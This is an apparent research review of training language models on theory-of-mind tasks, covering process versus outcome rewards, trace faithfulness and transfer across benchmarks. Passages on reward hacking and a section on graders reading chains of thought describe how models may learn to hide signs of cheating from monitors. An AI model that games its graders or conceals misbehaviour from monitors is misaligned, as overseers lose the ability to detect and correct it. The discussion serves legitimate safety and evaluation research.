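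When they did this after layer 56 of Llama 3 70B, the model answered "tea", because the copied vector already contained the word. But between layers 34 and 52, the same operation made it answer "beer", which was not the answer to either story. The lookback account predicts this. In those layers, the vector from the tea story contains "first drink" and not yet "tea", and the first drink in the coffee story is beer. This result would be hard to explain if the model were carrying the name of a drink forward from the start.

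A third lookback deals with what people can see. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he knows what is in her cup, and the right answer about him changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying vectors from a story with this sentence into one that says he can't see her produced the same change. In layers 10 to 23, copying the vectors at the sentence about visibility was enough, and after layer 31, copying those at the question and answer was enough. In between, the experimenters had to copy both, which suggests that the lookback from the question to the visibility sentence happens in these layers.

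These stories are much simpler than the key story. Each character's belief is either correct or missing, nobody moves an object without another character seeing, and all questions are first order. In stories where neither character can see the other, the model only needs to remember who filled what, which tests memory as much as theory of mind. The visibility lookback is closer to belief tracking, and Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, whose characters can be wrong. They analysed 80 examples that the model answered correctly, so their results show how it succeeds but give little evidence of how often it does.

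*Mechanist* (2026) provides internal evidence from much smaller models. It identifies "belief heads" in Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. These are attention heads that help separate facts about the world from beliefs that the prompt assigns to someone. In the 1B model, the effects of masking these heads developed during initial training along with the abilities, and similar heads turned up in OLMo, a different family of models. The prompts state the belief outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what the person saw.

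Prakash and colleagues studied three models, including Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the largest of the Qwen models that Oh and colleagues later trained to write rules. Before that training, the model could already work out a character's belief from a simple story without writing anything. An outcome reward does not discourage this, so the trained model might still find the answer internally and write a trace alongside it. A trace isn't always needed for good results, since the models that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on answers alone did well on Hi-ToM without one. On longer stories, the internal method may fail and the written steps may become necessary. Jia and Mu's edit tests point in this direction, since their models depended more on the trace when the question was hard.

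Internal methods could also test directly whether the answer depends on the written trace. An experimenter could block the answer's attention to the story, so that it can draw only on the trace. But the model might still answer "drawer" without using the written words, because it was reading the story while it wrote the trace, and the vectors at the trace's tokens can hold information about who saw what that the words don't express. A model that writes "reasoning process here", as Lu and colleagues' 0.5B model did, could store the answer in the vectors for those three words. The experimenter would therefore also have to edit the belief stated in the trace and recompute the trace's vectors without access to the story. If the answer then follows the edited belief, it depends on the written words.

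## Does rewarding the steps make them more faithful?

Nobody seems to have run such an edit test on a theory-of-mind model trained with a process reward. Answers to the question therefore still depend mostly on argument, and the available evidence mainly concerns whether the steps are valid, which is related to faithfulness but distinct from it.

### The argument for rewarding steps

An outcome reward gives the true and the false account of the key story the same score when both end in "drawer". A process reward scores the true account higher, so training with it should lead the model to produce fewer false steps.

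Rewarding the steps makes them more valid. They become more faithful only if the model also uses them to reach its answers, and there is some reason to expect it to start doing so once they are reliable. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to 85% of questions, while answering from the written steps is right for only 70%. A model rewarded only for its answers does better with the shortcut. If a step reward raises the accuracy of answering from the steps to 95%, the model then gets more answer reward by using them.

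The incentive to use the steps depends on how accurate the shortcut is. On Hi-ToM, simple rules seem to answer nearly every question, so a model would gain little by switching from the shortcut to its steps, even if the steps were very accurate. The incentive is therefore often weakest on the stories whose steps are easiest to label.

How the step score enters the total also matters. The table gives the GRPO advantages of the same four sampled traces under four designs.

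| Response | Outcome reward | Step point always added | Step point only with a right answer | Mixed cases discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right steps, right answer | +1 | +1.41 | +1.51 | +1 |
| Wrong steps, right answer | +1 | 0 | +0.30 | – |
| Right steps, wrong answer | −1 | 0 | −0.90 | – |
| Wrong steps, wrong answer | −1 | −1.41 | −0.90 | −1 |

Always adding the step point removes the penalty for writing the right steps and then answering "box", even though this response's answer departs most clearly from its steps. Giving the point only when the answer is right restores the penalty, but then training again slightly encourages the false story about Anna. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) takes the approach in the last column, filtering out responses whose answer and reasoning quality disagree. Training then neither encourages nor discourages a mismatch.

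*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) is a controlled study of logical reasoning that rewarded both the answer and how well the reasoning trace matched a reference, and varied the weight given to each. Abductive problems require working back from observations to an explanation, and rewarding only the answer made performance on them worse than before reinforcement learning. Giving the trace a fifth of the weight was enough to reverse the loss. Inferring a belief from what someone does is also abductive, so a similar effect in theory of mind is plausible. But better performance on such problems doesn't establish that the answers depend on the steps.

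### The argument against

Each of these rewards depends only on the question and the response. Suppose two models write the same correct account of who saw what and give the same answer, but one gets its answer from the account and the other from a shortcut. Both receive the same reward, so it doesn't favour the model that uses its account. Their rewards can differ only on questions where the shortcut fails.

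A model can therefore learn to write an account that scores well and to find the right answer without connecting the two. This could happen even if a simulator labelled every step perfectly. If the grader is imperfect, the model can also learn to write false or empty steps that score well. Experiments on other tasks have found that rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning trace can make the trace less revealing.

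*VeriGate* (2026) points out that the models used to score reasoning steps can be biased or badly calibrated, and that a model in training can exploit them. *Thyme* (2025), a paper on training a model to reason about images, reports that performance fell when training used such a score. A model with 72 billion parameters rated the writing and logic of the whole thinking process, and a high rating increased the reward for a right answer. The paper attributes the drop to the rating, which it calls "highly subjective" and easy to "hack". The drop is consistent with that explanation, but noisy ratings could also lower performance without any exploitation.

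### Wrong steps and right answers in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of training on a natural-language task. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step in the trace.

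To train on answers, they sampled 96 traces per problem, kept those that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process. To train on steps, they either fine-tuned the model on human-written solutions or sampled 96 candidates for each step and kept the one a reward model scored highest. At test time, they chose among 96 answers by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

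| Training | Choice of answer | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) | Range for trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rewarded | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 | 7.9–31.7 |
| Human solutions imitated | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 | 4.8–18.0 |
| Answers rewarded | Reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 | 2.1–22.8 |
| Human solutions imitated | Reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 | 0.6–8.3 |
| Human solutions imitated, then answers rewarded | Reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 | 0.5–6.9 |
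| Human solutions imitated, then steps rewarded | Reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 | 0.5–7.1 |

The first two rows show the best-known result. The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained on answers was much more likely to reach a right answer through a wrong step. The lower end of each range counts only traces that both raters faulted, and the upper end counts traces that either rater faulted. In the first row, the raters agreed on only about a quarter of the traces that at least one of them faulted, even though they had a correct solution to refer to. The ranges for the first two rows overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

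The last two rows, which get less attention, show that rewarding the steps gave no fewer trace errors than rewarding the answers once the model had imitated human solutions and a reward model helped choose the answer at test time. So the low trace error seems to come largely from the human solutions and the reward model's help at test time. The training reward did matter for a model that had only seen a few worked examples in its prompt. Training it to produce traces that a reward model scored highly, instead of just keeping the ones with right answers, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

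That reward model had learned only from labels for the final answer, yet its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may not hold in domains where wrong steps lead to right answers more often than in mathematics. Belief questions are one such domain, so a reward model trained only on answers could learn to score the false account of Anna highly.

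Later work supports the warning to some extent. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final verdict on a piece of reasoning, then tested whether they could find the first wrong step. On AI agent tasks, three Qwen3 models became more accurate at finding it, by 5.4, 4.5 and 2.5 points. The gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that agents often fail by leaving out an action or gathering too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find. Belief traces can also fail by omission. A trace that never mentions Ben's departure may contain only true statements and still give no basis for the answer.

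A low trace error would not establish faithfulness in any case, because whether a trace is valid is a separate question from whether the model used it. In one problem from Uesato and colleagues' test set, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on answers correctly calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. The quoted statement is nonsense, so the trace is invalid, but the model may well have used the multiplication it wrote down, in which case the trace is at least partly faithful.

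Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations. Some later papers are less careful. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares rewards for small mathematical models, states in its survey of earlier work that process feedback encourages "more faithful stepwise reasoning", but it did not measure this. In the same passage, it warns that process feedback can produce needlessly long traces unless something limits their length, as happened when Social-R1's 8B model was trained without the length reward.

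### What changed in Social-R1's traces

The most detailed evidence in theory of mind comes from Social-R1. Wu and colleagues compared traces from the 8B model trained on the full reward with traces from versions trained on only part of it. They were looking for what they call reasoning parasitism, in which a model starts from the answer options and justifies one of them instead of reasoning from the story.

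The first measure is how often a trace mentions the options in each of the four stages. The outcome-only model often mentioned them more than five times in the first stage, which is meant for collecting cues from the story. The model with the full reward hardly mentioned them until the last stage, where it averaged about 1.3 mentions.

This difference is limited evidence of faithfulness because the training reward directly targeted early mentions of the options. GPT-4o, which scores traces for the structure reward, has instructions to lower the score of any trace that mentions the options before the inference phase. The count therefore confirms that the model learned to avoid early mentions, but the model could still rely on the options without mentioning them early. Trace length may also contribute to the difference, since a longer trace has more room for mentions and the outcome-only model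 had no length reward.

An example from Wu and colleagues illustrates the problem. A robot called Grimmo lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human. He spins with his arms out, like a top or a dancer, and the model has to choose whether he might be copying a cloud, a turning planet, a dancer or a glowing mushroom that spins in the wind. The outcome-only model wrote that it needed to look at the options first, went back and forth between them, and wrongly chose the dancer. The model with the full reward correctly chose the mushroom and named no option by its letter until the end.

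But in its trace, the model rules out a floating cloud, then a planet's rotation, and then suggests that glowing mushrooms "could be spinning in the wind". The story mentions glowing fungi, but it doesn't mention wind, and the only thing it describes as spinning in the valley is Grimmo. The wind and the spinning mushrooms come from the fourth option. The model seems to have gone through the options one by one without using their labels, which a count of explicit references such as "option A" would miss.

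In the example about Isabella, who loves rainforests and has to choose where to invite Ethan, the same model's trace looks even more like a justification for a known answer. It starts with her interest in nature, adds the unsupported idea that the trip is a compromise with her mother's tastes, and ends with the museum tour, which is the answer in the key. It also includes the claim that visiting historical sites in a city would let her pursue her passion for eco-tourism. Wu and colleagues present this trace as an example of human-like reasoning.

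Human auditors judged each reasoning stage in 80 cases from the eight benchmarks. The strong comparison models identified the cues correctly in more than 80% of cases, but their accuracy dropped by nearly 25 points when interpreting those cues as evidence of someone's mental state. The model rewarded only for final answers often did better on the final answer than on the stages before it. Some of its right answers must therefore have followed wrong steps, as in the mathematical experiments. This is the best evidence so far that the argument about outcome rewards applies to theory of mind.

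The evidence that rewarding content fixes the problem is weaker. Removing the content reward lowered the share of correct interpretations from 77.5% to 71.3%, and the share of correctly identified goals from 75.0% to 68.8%. With 80 cases, each drop is five cases. Even if the auditors judged the same stories for both models, and the models differed on only five, all favouring the full model, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time (two-sided sign test). If the models also differed on other cases in both directions, the evidence would be weaker still.

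The last analysis added distracting details to 40 stories without changing the correct answers. In one, a football fan leaves the stadium when his injured favourite player is about to come on against medical advice. The longer version adds a flickering scoreboard and a newsletter about putting long-term health before winning. The full model and DeepSeek-R1 remained about equally accurate, but DeepSeek-R1's traces became much longer while the full model's grew only slightly. Of the Social-R1 versions, the one trained only on outcomes lost the most robustness.

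Wu and colleagues chose these 40 stories from cases that both the full model and DeepSeek-R1 had originally answered correctly. The other versions of Social-R1 didn't have to pass this filter, so they may already have been wrong about some of the original stories. This makes the full model look more robust by comparison. Also, not all the details are clearly irrelevant. One wrong option is that the fan left because of frustration with the coach's disregard for player safety, and the newsletter's message about health could make that more plausible.

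Together, the analyses suggest that the full reward produced more valid traces, though the audit is too small to show how much of the improvement is due to the content reward. They do not show whether the answers depend on those traces, because Wu and colleagues did not change any of the steps and check whether the answer changed too. A model that chose the mushroom first and then wrote a careful account of Grimmo's surroundings could do equally well in the audit.

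### Keeping graders away from the trace

Developers of the largest models have a further reason to be careful about rewarding traces, which they call chains of thought. They monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, and if training also scores it, a model may learn to leave those signs out.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The stated purpose is to stop models from learning to evade monitoring.

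By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's practice. It also explained that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat, and that OpenAI tests for this during training and before deployment.

How much harm a grader does probably depends on how strongly and for how long it influences training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses graders that had read the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed. The guideline is therefore better seen as a precaution than as a response to damage in those models.

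Social-R1 conflicts with this guideline, since both its structure judge and its content reward model read the reasoning. A simulator that checked every sentence of the trace would have labels that are harder to game, but it would conflict with the guideline too, because the model would still be learning to write for a grader. The guideline is meant for frontier models, and the reasoning of a 4B research model that answers questions about keys and museums contains little that a monitor would need to catch. The conflict would become serious if a company added a belief reward to the training of a model that also does other work, because the model might keep writing for a grader on tasks where monitors rely on its trace.

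DEL-ToM avoids much of this problem because the model that writes the traces never learns from the verifier's scores. That would change if someone trained the model on the selected traces.

### Scoring a separate belief field

A possible compromise is to let the model reason freely, then write its conclusions about beliefs in a separate field. The grader would read only that field and the answer. In version 1 of the key story, the field could list where each person last saw the key and who was present at each move. A simulator could check this list, and the fixed format would avoid most of the difficulty of recognising beliefs in ordinary prose. BASIS and the search agents trained by Sin and colleagues already have such fields, but neither study tested whether the field protects the free reasoning.

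Under ordinary GRPO, a high score for the field also reinforces the reasoning before it, even if the reasoning itself is not scored. A trainer could instead apply the field's score only to the field's tokens. The reasoning would then be trained only by the answer's score, but it would get no direct credit for helping the model fill in the field correctly.

Under this indirect pressure, the free reasoning may stay informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the frontier scales of the time did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor, and that models tend to be easier to monitor when they think for longer. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict properties of the model's behaviour, such as whether it is being deceptive. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a trace can help a monitor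 predict an answer even if the model reached it another way. And the small models that Lu and colleagues trained stopped writing much reasoning, which leaves a monitor little to read.

A model can also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed the architecture of its models so that they can compute for longer before producing each token of the chain of thought. This seems to make them more capable but may make their reasoning less transparent. Hiding the chain of thought from graders removes one incentive to write misleading text, but it can't make a model write down what it has worked out internally.

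The larger unsolved problem is making the answer depend on the field. Suppose the model wrongly writes in the field that Ben thinks Anna thinks the key is in the box, then correctly answers "drawer". If training rewards the answer separately, it encourages the model to ignore the field. Sin and colleagues' search agents are also a reason for caution, since their answers did not improve when their belief lines became more accurate.

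Rewarding agreement between the field and the answer would discourage such mismatches. *Thyme* tested a similar reward for consistency between reasoning and answer. The paper lists the rating of reasoning quality as an unhelpful addition, but not the consistency reward. However, a model can also make the field and the answer agree by choosing its answer first and filling in the field to match. If the field already contains the belief that the question asks about, the model can make them agree just by copying.

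A stricter design would generate the answer in a separate pass that receives the question and the field but not the story or the free reasoning. The answer would then have to depend on the field, apart from whatever the model could guess from the question. Uesato and colleagues warn that traces may not reflect a model's reasoning, but they make an exception for strictly modular systems of this sort. The field would have to contain everything the answer needs, which is feasible for the location of a key but much harder for a question about whether someone's action was reasonable or how they felt about it. The first pass could also still find the answer by a shortcut and then write a field that leads to it. The answer would depend on the stated beliefs, but the model might not have arrived at those beliefs by tracking what anyone saw.

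## Do the gains carry over to longer stories and higher-order beliefs?

A longer story gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that each belief-tracking step is right 95% of the time, that errors are independent, and that the answer is right only if every step is. The model would then answer correctly 77% of the time when a story takes five steps, and 60% of the time when it takes ten.

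| Accuracy per step | 5 steps all right | 10 steps all right | 20 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

On these assumptions, a step reward that raised per-step accuracy from 95% to 98% would add 13 percentage points to accuracy on a five-step question and 31 on a twenty-step one. An outcome reward also becomes less informative as traces grow, because a trace with one wrong step in twenty can get the same zero as one with every step wrong.

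But errors are often not independent. If a model handles three quarters of all stories perfectly and gets 80% of the steps right in the rest, its accuracy per step is still 95%, but it gets ten steps all right 78% of the time, instead of the 60% expected if errors were independent. A wrong step can also be harmless if the model corrects it later or if it concerns a character who doesn't affect the answer. However, steps may get harder in longer stories, which would make accuracy fall faster than the table shows.

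The calculation also assumes that a longer story needs more steps. One of the Hi-ToM stories that Lu and colleagues print has three chapters and five people. In the first chapter, Olivia moves a tangerine to the blue pantry and leaves. Chloe leaves next and never returns. In the last chapter, the tangerine is in the blue pantry again when Olivia leaves. Oliver then moves it to a red drawer and leaves, and Lily moves it to a green suitcase.

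The question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. The answer is the blue pantry, and the last two chapters can't change it because Chloe missed them. Every fourth-order question about four different people in this story has that same answer, while the five first-order questions have three different answers, depending on the person named. A model could therefore get all the fourth-order questions right without reading the names, even though those questions look harder.

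### Higher orders than in training

Lu and colleagues trained on orders zero to three and tested on 600 fourth-order questions from the same generator.

| Fourth-order accuracy (%) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.83 | 85.83 | 88.17 |
| 1.5B | 25.17 | 89.33 | 86.17 |
| 3B | 27.50 | 88.17 | 92.67 |
| 7B | 28.83 | 82.83 | 94.00 |
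| 7B-1M | 17.83 | 94.50 | 93.67 |

The high fourth-order scores may come from the Hi-ToM shortcut rather than from strong transfer to a new order. A rule that ignores the question and answers with where the object was when the first person left should usually be right at fourth order. Nine of the ten trained models did better on these questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole, which includes easier orders. Even the 0.5B model reached 86% after reinforcement learning, though its whole trace for the tomato story was the placeholder from its prompt.

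In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained versions of a 7B Qwen2.5 model on different orders of Hi-ToM questions. Each version got 900 training questions and an outcome reward. The scores suggest that the test had 120 questions per order, so differences of less than about 10 points mean little.

| Orders in training | 1st order (%) | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order |
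|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| 1 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 59.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 62.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| 1 to 4 | 63.3 | 71.7 | 85.8 | 94.2 |

Training on second-order questions alone lowered first-order accuracy from 65.8% to 41.7%, and training on fourth-order questions alone lowered it to 35.0%. These losses are more revealing than the gains, because someone who can work out what Ben thinks Anna thinks should also be able to say what Ben thinks.

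The fourth-order model's scores resemble those of the rule that ignores the question. On simple one-chapter stories, that rule should score 44%, 61%, 78% and 90% on the four orders, and the model scored 4 to 9 points lower on each. This is only suggestive, because Hi-ToM also has longer stories and deceptive claims.

Training on first-order questions alone had the opposite effect. It rewards a model for finding where the object was when the one named person left. This rule fails more often as the order rises, and accuracy fell steadily from 75.0% to 27.5%. A model trained on orders one to three can't ignore the question, because it would get too many first-order answers wrong. It could instead learn to find where the object was when the first of the named people left. That rule needs no new skill to handle a fourth name, which would explain why fourth-order accuracy stayed at 94.2% when fourth-order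 questions were added to the training data.

Zhong and colleagues ran a better test of transfer on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcut in their audit. They trained a 7B model only on first-order questions and tested it on second-order ones. The table compares the results with those of their main experiment, whose training data included first-order, second-order and attitude questions.

| Second-order accuracy on OpenToM (%) | Trained on first order | Trained on both orders |
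|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 65.33 | 77.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with a trace | 74.33 | 87.67 |

The gains from both methods carried over, since both beat the untrained model's 45.67%, and reinforcement learning scored 9 points higher than fine-tuning. Its lead was largest on questions that ask for an object's exact location, at 59% against 44%. On second-order questions, reinforcement learning led by 10 points when the training data included such questions. Leaving them out lowered its score by 13 points and fine-tuning's by 12. Reinforcement learning was therefore better at second-order questions in both cases, but it depended on training with them at least as much as fine-tuning did.

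Some second-order questions may also be easier than they look. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Joseph sees Sergio move a banana, and the question is whether Joseph thinks Sergio thinks it is still in its original place. The answer is no, and it would also be no if the question were only whether Joseph thinks the banana is still there. The same is true of their other second-order example, in which Lorenzo watches James throw away a plum. A model trained on first-order questions could get such questions right by ignoring the second character's beliefs. It would help to score separately the questions whose answers change when those beliefs are ignored.

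In the same experiment, the model scored 84.78% on ToMATO after reinforcement learning and 81.74% after fine-tuning, up from 62.22% before training. About three quarters of the 3-point difference comes from questions about knowledge, on which reinforcement learning led by 11 points, and most of the rest from questions about intentions. On second-order beliefs, the two methods were less than a point apart.

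### The same events in more words

ExploreToM has two versions of each story, a raw list of events and a longer, filled-in narrative that a language model wrote from that list. Lu and colleagues trained on raw stories and tested on both versions, so their test changes the wording and length but not the underlying events.

| Accuracy on ExploreToM (%) | Raw stories | Filled-in stories |
|---|---|---|
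| GPT-4o | 67.35 | 62.48 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 65.01 | 64.73 |
| Five Qwen models before training, average | 51.9 | 47.0 |
| After reinforcement learning, average | 92.2 | 74.7 |
| After fine-tuning on answers alone, average | 94.0 | 74.6 |

The trained models keep much of their gain on filled-in stories, where they score about 28 points above the untrained ones. But they lose 15 to 21 points when the wording changes, while GPT-4o loses 5 and DeepSeek-v3 almost none. Much of what the small models learned must therefore depend on the template. Writing a trace doesn't seem to help with the new wording, because both kinds of training give the same average on filled-in stories.

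Flaws in the filled-in stories may explain some of the drop. In one raw story, Brody moves a typewriter to a cardboard box while Lucas secretly watches. In the filled-in version, the typewriter "glided off its perch", in a sentence that doesn't mention who moved it. If a filled-in story omits or blurs an event, the original answer may no longer follow. The test also provides little evidence about whether errors accumulate, since the extra sentences are mostly description and add few beliefs to track.

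Zhong and colleagues found that changing the setting of the stories lowered scores much more after fine-tuning on answers than after reinforcement learning with a trace. They used GPT-5 to move OpenToM's household stories to a hospital, a museum, and an airport or aircraft cabin, while keeping the reasoning about minds the same. The average score fell by about 7 points after fine-tuning, from 83.14% to 75.99%, and by less than a point after reinforcement learning, from 89.14% to 88.22%.

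A similar test on MMToM moved the videos and stories from an apartment to five other places, such as ancient Egypt and outer space. Reinforcement learning fell from 83.30% to an average of 80.86%, and fine-tuning fell from 74.30% to about 67%. (Zhong and colleagues print 68.99% for the fine-tuned model, but its five scores average 66.99%.)

Two differences could explain why the trace helped here but not in Lu and colleagues' test. Zhong and colleagues' models had less chance to rely on a shortcut tied to the template, because OpenToM passed the audit and ExploreToM failed it. Zhong and colleagues also changed their stories less, rewriting one narrative as another instead of turning a bare list of events into prose.

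These results fit the hypothesis in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that training with outcome rewards makes models more robust instead of giving them new ways to reason. A more robust model would apply a skill it already has whether a story is set in a kitchen or a hospital, but robustness alone would not help it answer a kind of question it couldn't answer before.

### Other datasets

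Lu and colleagues also tested their models on ToMi, which they hadn't used for training. Average accuracy over the five models rose from 48.2% to 73.1% with reinforcement learning and to 79.1% with fine-tuning on answers. But ToMi is similar to the training data, since its template stories also describe people who move objects between containers and leave.

Sarangi and Salam's main experiment covers more distant datasets. They trained the 7B model on Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, alone and in every combination, for a total of seven mixtures. Each mixture had 900 questions from every dataset it included. A correct answer earned 1 point and the correct format earned 0.1. Their algorithm, REINFORCE++, resembles GRPO but compares each response with the whole training batch rather than with other responses to the same question. For each mixture, they kept the version of the model that did best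 on validation questions.

The twelve test tasks are ExploreToM, FANToM's two-choice questions, the four orders of Hi-ToM question, four kinds of OpenToM question, and two FANToM tasks that ask for a list of people. The OpenToM stories came from that dataset's longer version. No model trained on OpenToM, the list tasks, or fourth-order questions.

| Accuracy (%) | ExploreToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
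|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.5 | 20.5 | 40.6 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| Untrained, prompted to reason step by step | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | 82.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | 91.5 | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 85.1 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5 | 93.0 | 71.7 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 83.2 | 24.0 | 81.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
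| FANToM and ExploreToM | 79.0 | 91.0 | 42.5 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | 81.1 | 92.0 | 81.2 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every model improved greatly on the datasets it was trained on and hardly at all on the others. The second row is the fairest baseline because its model, like the trained ones, reasons before answering. Compared with that row, scores changed by −2.3 to +2.6 points on OpenToM and by −2.1 to +2.9 on the lists. The model trained on all three datasets did no better on OpenToM than models trained on one.

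Accuracy on some question types changed in ways the averages don't show. Training on FANToM alone raised accuracy on OpenToM's first-order location questions from 79% to 90%, but lowered it on second-order location questions and on questions about whether an object had become harder to reach. With 100 questions of each location type and this many comparisons, one gain of that size could be due to chance.

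The list tasks are the most surprising failure, because they use the same conversations as the FANToM training questions. In one task, the model lists who could answer a certain question, and in the other, it lists who has access to a piece of information. All four mixtures with FANToM made the model worse at the first task and better at the second, so the average stayed flat. With all three datasets, the score on the first task fell from 48.0% to 34.8%, and the score on the second rose from 38.0% to 48.8%.

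Lists are harder than two-choice questions because one wrong name makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judged each of four people correctly 91.5% of the time, with independent errors, it would get 70% of the lists right. The trained models scored far below that, so they may have learned something narrower than tracking who knows what. The untrained model scored only 27% on the two-choice questions, where guessing gives 50%, so it usually chose the wrong option. Learning to choose the other option would raise its score even if it tracked beliefs no better. Sarangi and Salam added true-belief and factual questions to the training data to discourage this, but that may not have been enough.

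*Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026), a revised version of the paper, appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Its main conclusion is still that small models struggle to learn a general theory of mind this way, but the abstract no longer describes the models as "hacking" statistical patterns. The abstract adds that accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks sometimes improves, but at unpredictable points in training and without carrying over to other unfamiliar benchmarks. In the 2025 version, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets stayed flat throughout training. If such gains appear and disappear during training, a transfer result can depend on when the experimenter stops.

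Zhong and colleagues found some transfer in the other direction when they trained on OpenToM and tested on two datasets with different stories and question formats.

| Accuracy (%) | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Fine-tuned on OpenToM answers | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a trace on OpenToM | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a trace on the test dataset itself | 90.0 | 94.3 |

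When models were trained on OpenToM, only reinforcement learning improved results on both ToMATO and ExploreToM, and fine-tuning on answers made results on ToMATO clearly worse. But the gains from reinforcement learning were modest, at about an eighth of those from training directly on ToMATO and just over a quarter of those from training directly on ExploreToM.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size doesn't explain why Zhong and colleagues' results differ from Sarangi and Salam's, since both teams trained 7B versions of Qwen2.5. Their results agree where their experiments overlap. Zhong and colleagues' 7B model fell from 43.6% to about 35% on Hi-ToM after training on ExploreToM with each of the three training methods. Sarangi and Salam's model fell from 44.4% to 37.1% after the same kind of training.

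The training data is a more likely explanation. All three of Sarangi and Salam's training datasets failed the shortcut audit, while OpenToM passed. When Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM, accuracy on ExploreToM rose by 9 points, but when Sarangi and Salam trained on ExploreToM, accuracy on OpenToM rose by less than 1 point. A rule such as naming the last container helps in ExploreToM but may be useless or harmful elsewhere. A model that can't find such a rule is more likely to learn something general. The comparison is confounded, however, because Zhong and colleagues also used about three times as many training questions as Sarangi and Salam had from each dataset, and a learning rate 40 times higher.

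The measured gain also depends on the test. Lu and colleagues trained on a mixture of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM and saw large gains on ToMi, while Sarangi and Salam trained on the same two datasets and gained only 2 points on OpenToM. Both results would make sense if the models learned rules about people moving objects in template stories, because those rules would work on ToMi but not on OpenToM's longer narratives about people with preferences.

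### Does rewarding the steps improve transfer?

All the results so far in this section come from outcome rewards or fine-tuning on answers. Social-R1 provides the best comparison with a process reward. Its models were trained on ToMBench-Hard and never on Hi-ToM. The table shows how Wu and colleagues' models performed on Hi-ToM's 600 questions.

| Accuracy on Hi-ToM (%) | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.17 | 55.00 |
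| Outcome reward only | 52.83 | 62.33 |
| Full reward | 65.83 | 70.83 |
| Without the length reward | 64.00 | 62.67 |
| Without the structure reward | 56.17 | 70.67 |
| Without the content reward | 58.50 | 69.50 |

The full reward beat the outcome reward by 13 points (78 questions) at 4B and 8.5 points (51 questions) at 8B. Both differences are larger than the choice of test questions alone would likely produce, though a lucky training run could explain some of the gain.

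At 8B, nearly all of the gain depends on the length reward. Without it, accuracy falls to 62.67%, about the same as with the outcome reward alone, while removing the content reward lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points. The length reward may stop the model from writing so much that it loses track or runs out of room to answer. When Gong and colleagues cut short the thinking of an untrained Qwen3 8B, it reached 70.6% on Hi-ToM, almost exactly the accuracy of Social-R1's fully trained 8B model. The two studies used different set-ups, so the match may be a coincidence, but shorter thinking could account for a gain of this size without any improvement in the steps.

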